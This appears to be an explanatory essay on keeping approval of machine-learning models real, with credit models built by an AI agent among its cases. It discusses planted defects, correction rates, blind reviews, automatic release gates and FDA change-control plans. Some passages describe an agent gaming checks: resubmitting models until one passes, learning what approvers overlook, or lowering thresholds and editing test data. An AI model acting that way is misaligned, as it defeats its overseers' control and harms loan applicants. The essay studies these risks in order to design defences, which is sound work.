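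US mortgage companies relied on one another's checks on a much larger scale. On 20 September 2010, GMAC Mortgage announced a possible problem with the way it signed court documents and temporarily suspended evictions in 23 states. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes robo-signing as having a small number of people sign a large number of affidavits and other legal documents. Courts often used affidavits, which are sworn statements, to decide whether a lender could take someone's home.

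The Federal Reserve and three other US agencies examined 14 mortgage servicers, which collect payments and handle foreclosures for the owners of loans. They interviewed staff and reviewed about 2,800 borrowers' files. Many people who signed affidavits had not personally checked the documents or didn't know enough about the facts they were swearing to. Most of the servicers had too few staff, and the examiners found that managers overemphasized output and deadlines. The FDIC, one of the four agencies, also listed inadequate training as a deficiency.

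The servicers often had outside law firms prepare the affidavits. Some assumed that the investors who owned the loans were overseeing these firms, so they checked little more than whether a firm was on an investor's approved list. Others relied on outside service companies to supervise the lawyers, but employees of those companies were also signing affidavits without reviewing the facts. A borrower's file could therefore pass through several organisations without anyone properly checking it.

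According to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), the financial industry believed that a few employees had skipped procedures but that the facts in the documents were accurate. The panel feared that robo-signing might have concealed much deeper problems. The agencies' review supported parts of both views. The borrowers in the sample were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers generally had enough documentation to foreclose. But some affidavits gave the wrong amount owed, typically by less than $500, and nearly half of these errors went against the borrower.

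The examiners also found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead. In some, the borrower had legal protection as a member of the armed forces or had just filed for bankruptcy. In others, the servicer had already approved a trial change to the loan. The agencies said their sample was too small to estimate how many such cases there were across the industry, and they didn't review the complete payment history of each loan.

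Signing without checking can look harmless when most files are sound, because it harms only the few borrowers whose files are not. The same could happen with credit models if most of the agent's submissions are good. But a model's fitness for use is harder to check than an amount owed, so if a second approver relies on the first, the lender may take much longer to discover the first one's mistake.

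## How can approval be kept real, and which approvals can software give?

The lender cannot tell from its approval rate whether its approvers examine the models. It can learn more by giving the approvers some models whose faults it knows.

### Planted defects

Someone outside the approval team takes a sound candidate model and adds a fault, such as by swapping two income columns or letting borrowers from the training data into the test sample. They then put the faulty model in the approvers' queue among the real candidates. Anthropic used the same method when it planted dangerous commands among its testers' permission requests.

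Suppose the lender plants 20 defective models and the approvers find the fault in 14. Their measured catch rate is 14/20, or 70%, but 20 is a small sample. A standard way to allow for luck is to keep every true catch rate p for which the measured 70% would be an unsurprising result:

|0.70 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20)

The right-hand side is 1.96 standard deviations of the measured rate if the true rate is p. Solving for p gives a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%. The approvers may be missing anywhere from about one in seven such defects to about half.

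If the approvers caught 140 of 200 planted models, the interval would narrow to 63% to 76%, but the lender could hardly spare the time for that many. At two hours a model, even 20 take 40 hours, which is four weeks of the approvers' time. Planting one a week would spread the work over 20 weeks. If the approvers then caught only 11 of the next 20, the fall could easily be due to chance.

A test with planted defects also covers only the faults someone thought to plant, and these may be easier to find than real ones. An approver who refused every model would catch all 20, so the lender should also include some models it has already examined thoroughly and believes to be sound. It should then count how many of those the approvers refuse. It should tell approvers that it plants defects, but not when. The deployment service needs its own list of the planted models so that it never activates one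 the approvers missed.

### What a low correction rate means

An organisation might prefer to judge its approvers and agents from ordinary work. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes that an AI agent earn more freedom this way, one skill at a time. At first, a person reviews every draft in a sandbox. At the next level, a person approves outputs before they have outside effects, and at the highest level the agent works alone under monitoring. The main evidence is the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. To move up from the sandbox, an agent must have a correction rate that is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. It must also pass a validated quality score if one is available. A person must then authorise the move.

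Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. If reviewers never correct sound work, the rate is

share of outputs that are defective × share of defects caught

If 10% of an agent's outputs are defective and the reviewer catches 80% of those, the correction rate is 8%. The rate falls to 3% if the agent improves until only 3.75% of its outputs are defective, but also if the agent stays the same and the reviewer catches only 30% of defects. An inattentive reviewer could therefore help an agent that hasn't improved qualify for more freedom.

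Planted defects can separate these two cases by showing what share of defects reviewers catch. Dividing the 3% correction rate by that share gives a defect rate of 3.75% (the improved agent's) if reviewers catch 80% of planted defects, or 10% (the original rate) if they catch 30%. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic planted checks but do not say how many an organisation needs. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI model as the judge. It had no significance tests and did not measure reviewers' attention.

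The system also automatically takes freedom away from the agent when the correction rate gets too high or the work is too unfamiliar. An inattentive reviewer would weaken this safeguard as well, because the correction rate stays low when nobody looks for mistakes.

A rise in the lender's refusal rate or its rework rate (the share of models that approvers send back for changes) could come from stricter approvers, worse models or a standard that nobody explained to the agent. The lender should also count resubmissions, because an agent that keeps adjusting a model until someone accepts it may be learning what approvers overlook.

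### Blind second reviews

The lender can also have its other approver examine a random sample of models without seeing the first decision. This prevents the second approver from copying the first, but how often they agree is a poor measure of quality. If each approved 92% of models at random, they would still agree 0.92² + 0.08², or about 85%, of the time.

It is more useful to compare the faults they find. Suppose one approver finds eight faults in the sample, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists. The approver with six faults found half of the other's eight. If that approver finds half of all faults, there are about 12 in total. Together they have found ten different faults, so about two remain. In general, the estimated total is

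faults found by one approver × faults found by the other ÷ faults found by both

The estimate assumes that a fault one approver finds is no easier than average for the other to find. Usually some faults are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A fault that neither approver could find from the evidence in the file would not affect the estimate.

### Time spent and later failures

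The registry can record how long an approver had the report open and whether they opened the detailed results. Long times mean little, since an approver may leave a report open over lunch, and requiring a minimum time would probably just lead approvers to leave reports open longer. Very short times are more informative, provided the lender has decided beforehand what an examination must include. Otherwise, the lender could end up arguing about whether a few seconds were enough, as happened over Cigna's denials.

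Failures after activation are the measure closest to what the lender cares about, but they arrive late. The careful approvers in the earlier example let through one defective model every ten weeks, or about five a year, and the defects might not show up in unpaid loans for another year. With such small numbers, the lender could take years to notice that its approvers had become twice as likely to miss a defect. Some failures will also come from a recession that no approver could have foreseen.

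For each failure, an investigator should therefore check whether the approver's file contained evidence of the fault. If it did, the approver missed it or accepted the risk. If it didn't, closer reading wouldn't have helped, and the lender needs better tests.

### Making refusal possible

If reviewers have ten hours a week and each model needs two, the registry should refuse a sixth submission that week. The lending team then has to choose five candidates or pay for more reviewers, and it can't shorten the reviews instead. The team could evade the limit by bundling several changes into one model, so a bundle that takes longer to review should count as more than one submission.

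Approvers should write reasons for approvals as well as refusals, because otherwise approving a model is less work than rejecting it. To give a useful reason for approving, the approver names the most worrying result in the file and explains why it is acceptable for this use. An approver could ask an AI assistant to write the reason, so the head of model risk should occasionally pick an approval and ask the approver to explain it in person.

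Approvers also need to be able to refuse without losing pay or prospects. They should report to the head of model risk, not to the lending team, and their bonuses shouldn't depend on how many models go live. If a senior manager outside the lending team overrules a refusal, that manager should have to sign the approval in their own name and give reasons, and the refusal should stay on record.

Finally, a model should not go live just because nobody answered the request for approval. The agent system that Jing tested refused requests that went unanswered. At the lender, a submission could lapse after two weeks, with a reminder to the other approver after one. The lender should count lapses separately from refusals, or a neglected queue would look like a strict review. The rule against going ahead without an answer shouldn't apply to switching off a harmful model or restoring an approved one.

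### Risk tiers and silence

Examining every change equally closely would waste much of the approvers' time. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* warns that heavy approval processes slow routine work and that people bypass them in emergencies. It divides changes to AI agents into three tiers:

- Low-risk changes, such as minor rewording of a prompt, need only automatic tests.
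- Medium-risk changes, such as connecting a new tool, also need review by a colleague.
- High-risk changes, such as a new model, more autonomy for the agent or altered safety limits, need automatic tests and approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner.

The automatic tests come before any human review, so people don't spend time on changes that have already failed. AWS also recommends defining the passing criteria in advance, rolling back automatically when quality falls below a threshold, and testing the rollback procedure every quarter.

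These are sensible ways to direct attention, but two details would cause problems at the lender. The business owner of a credit model is probably the head of lending, who wants the model to go live, so the owner's signature wouldn't replace an independent approver's. Someone other than the agent that made the change should also assign the tier, because a rewording that looks minor could remove the sentence that tells rejected applicants how to appeal.

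AWS also suggests that when an approver doesn't respond, the system could approve low-risk changes automatically and send higher-risk ones to a backup approver. The automatic approval is odd, because under AWS's own tiers a low-risk change doesn't need a human approver. Letting a change through after a delay defeats the purpose if the organisation wants a person to see it, and the delay is unnecessary otherwise.

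The rule would be dangerous if an organisation stretched "low-risk" to cover ordinary models. Suppose the lender's agent submits 50 models a week, of which 10% are defective, and the approvers examine five properly, catching 80% of the defects. If the other 45 went live after a timeout, the lender would activate about

5 × 10% × 20% + 45 × 10% = 4.6

defective models a week. Hurried reviews of all 50 let through 3.5. If unexamined models lapsed instead, the number would be 0.1.

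### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Organisations can also match review to risk by requiring a more experienced reviewer. In March 2026, after outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that the company's junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, attributes the plan to an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure.

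Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. However, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites CNBC's report of an internal note in which Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon may have added some checks without adopting the reported sign-off rule, but the public evidence doesn't establish what its engineers must now do. After an earlier interruption at its cloud business, Amazon did confirm that it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

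The one AI-related incident also shows how a rule about AI-written code can fail to address the problem. According to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and the company's systems let the error spread further than they should have. A senior engineer might have caught the bad advice, but limiting how much of the site one change could affect would have helped even if nobody caught it.

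### Models that software "blesses"

Software was approving models for release long before AI agents began producing them. TensorFlow Extended (TFX) is a Google platform for building pipelines that train, test and deploy models. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* describes how one program, the Evaluator, tests a new model and a baseline on the same data. If the new model meets the developers' criteria, the Evaluator marks it as "blessed" and a second program, the Pusher, deploys it. TensorFlow's *The Pusher TFX Pipeline Component* also recommends an optional check that the model can run on the production system.

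TFX is still in use. According to TensorFlow's *TFX*, version 1.21.0 works with TensorFlow 2.21, and users asked for help with TFX pipelines on Google's developer forum in April 2026.

No one has to look at an individual model in this process, but developers still choose the test data, the measures, the minimum scores and the largest permitted drop from the baseline. They also choose which groups to test separately, and if they name none, TFX checks only the overall result. In TensorFlow's sample code, a model needs an accuracy of at least 50% and must do essentially no worse than the last blessed model. The first model has no baseline, so it only has to reach 50%. A developer who copied the sample without changing that number could automatically deploy a very poor first model.

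An automatic gate applies the same test however many models it checks, but an agent can keep submitting models until one passes. Suppose the lender's gate requires a score of 80% on 6,400 borrowers. A model with a true accuracy of 79.5% will pass by luck about 16% of the time. If the agent submits ten such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%. An automatic gate therefore needs a limit on attempts as much as a human approver does, or a requirement that a model win repeatedly, like the one in EvoCast.

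*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that approves a new version of a medical model, approves it with conditions, sends it for clinical review or rejects it. A separate alarm warns when the version already in use may be unsafe, so a failed update doesn't distract from a failing live model. The team tested the system on conventional models with illustrative thresholds, partly using faults they had created. The tests show how the rules sort cases but not whether the thresholds would protect patients.

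### Approving future changes in advance

In the US, a medical device maker generally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For AI devices, this could mean a new review each time the company retrains a model. A predetermined change control plan avoids this repetition by letting the FDA review a set of future changes together with the device. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 edition.

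In a predetermined change control plan, the company lists the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, including the criteria for passing, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The earlier edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that a plan contain a limited number of changes that are specific enough to test. Retraining on new data from the same kind of patients and equipment may qualify. The device must keep its intended use.

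The company must say whether people or software will put each change into effect. The FDA will consider plans in which software makes changes automatically, and suggests that companies set clear boundaries for such updates. A significant change that falls outside the plan or fails its criteria will probably need a new submission. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from an authorised plan can face legal action under the medical device laws.

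*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve under one of these plans. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The updated version had to meet the original device's targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The company also had to confirm that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

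The plans work best for improvements that a company can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses adding them to European device law, points out that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot predict the changes they will need. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that an authorised plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. The EU's AI Act exempts planned changes from a new assessment but, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes, doesn't specify how precisely a company has to define them, so a vague plan could let software approve almost anything.

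### Who may change the rules

If a person approves a rule and software applies it, anyone who can change the rule can control every release. An agent that can't activate a model might still be able to lower the passing score from 80% to 75%, move difficult borrowers out of the test data or reclassify a new product as an existing one. In an ordinary TFX pipeline, the thresholds are a few lines of code, so anyone with permission to edit that code can change them.

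The FDA's arrangement is much stricter. A company generally needs a new FDA review to modify its authorised plan, because changing the plan can affect safety as much as changing the device. The lender can follow the same principle by requiring two approvers to sign each automatic-release rule and the hashes of its test code and settings. Neither approver may be an author of the rule or of the models it will release. The rule should expire after a fixed period, and the registry entry for each model released under it should name the rule and record that no person examined that version.

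In Weber and Taneja's framework, software can reduce an agent's freedom without human approval, but only a person can extend it. The lender's software could therefore reject a model, suspend an automatic-release rule or restore an approved version, but it could not raise its own limits or add a new kind of change to the list.

Automatic approval is easiest to defend when the change is small, the organisation can reverse it quickly, and reliable measurements would soon reveal a mistake. A model that ranks search suggestions can meet these conditions, because engineers can restore the old ranking in minutes and a bad suggestion does little harm. Credit models meet them less well. The lender can restore the old model just as fast, but applicants whom the new one wrongly rejected may already have gone without a loan, and the lender may need years to learn which approved borrowers default.

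The lender could still let software approve a narrow class of updates, as in the following scheme.

| Change | Who or what approves it | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining with the same design, inputs and use, within fixed limits | Software, under a rule that two people signed | No response needed |
| New input or model design for the same loans | One approver | The submission lapses |
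| New type of loan or applicant | Two approvers | The submission lapses |
| New ability, such as letting the model set interest rates | Two approvers, after new tests | The submission lapses |
| Change to the tests, thresholds or automatic-release rules | Two approvers who are not authors of the change | The old rules stay in force |

New uses and abilities need human approval because the existing tests were not designed for them. A model might pass every test of how well it predicts repayment and still set unfair interest rates. Changes to the tests also need human approval, even when they look minor, because every later automatic approval will depend on the changed tests.

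### Small steps that add up

A serious objection to automatic approval is that many small, permitted changes can add up to a large change that nobody approved. Suppose the lender's gate compares each model with the one before it and allows accuracy to fall by up to 0.2 percentage points. After 20 releases, accuracy could have dropped from 80% to 76%, even though every model passed. TFX could allow such a decline if developers set a loose limit, because its sample pipeline uses the latest blessed model as the baseline. A fixed minimum score would eventually stop the decline, but perhaps only after most of the damage had been done.

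One remedy is to compare new versions with a fixed reference as well. In Afdideh and colleagues' test on predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the first model detected 72.3% of cases. A later version detected 70.2%. Only a rate below 66% would by itself have triggered a clinical review, but the system sent this version to clinicians because it was 2.1 points below the first model, more than the permitted drop of 1.5. The system then approved the next version, which detected only 69.7%, and this is hard to reconcile with the same limit. The lender should test its gate on a series of slowly worsening models before relying on the written rule.

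The FDA clears some new devices by comparing them with an older device. To keep that baseline from shifting, the comparison must use the version of the older device from before any changes made under a plan, unless the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission. *Guidance Breakdown*, a summary by the consultancy The FDA Group, adds that companies must assess the combined effect of their planned changes as well as each change separately.

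Accuracy alone can miss a gradual change, because a model can accept and reject different people while its accuracy stays the same. The lender could run each new version on a set of recent applications and count the decisions that differ. If each monthly update may change at most 1% of decisions, the model after a year could differ from the original on up to 12%. The total will often be lower, since some decisions change back, but an agent that keeps pushing the model in one direction could get close to 12%.

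The lender could therefore release an update automatically only if it changes

- at most 1% of decisions compared with the current model, and
- at most 3% compared with the last version that a person examined.

Software could then make at least three updates before an approver had to look at the model again. The same limits should apply within each important group of applicants. If people with irregular incomes make up 2% of applicants, an update could reverse the decisions for half of them while changing only 1% of all decisions.
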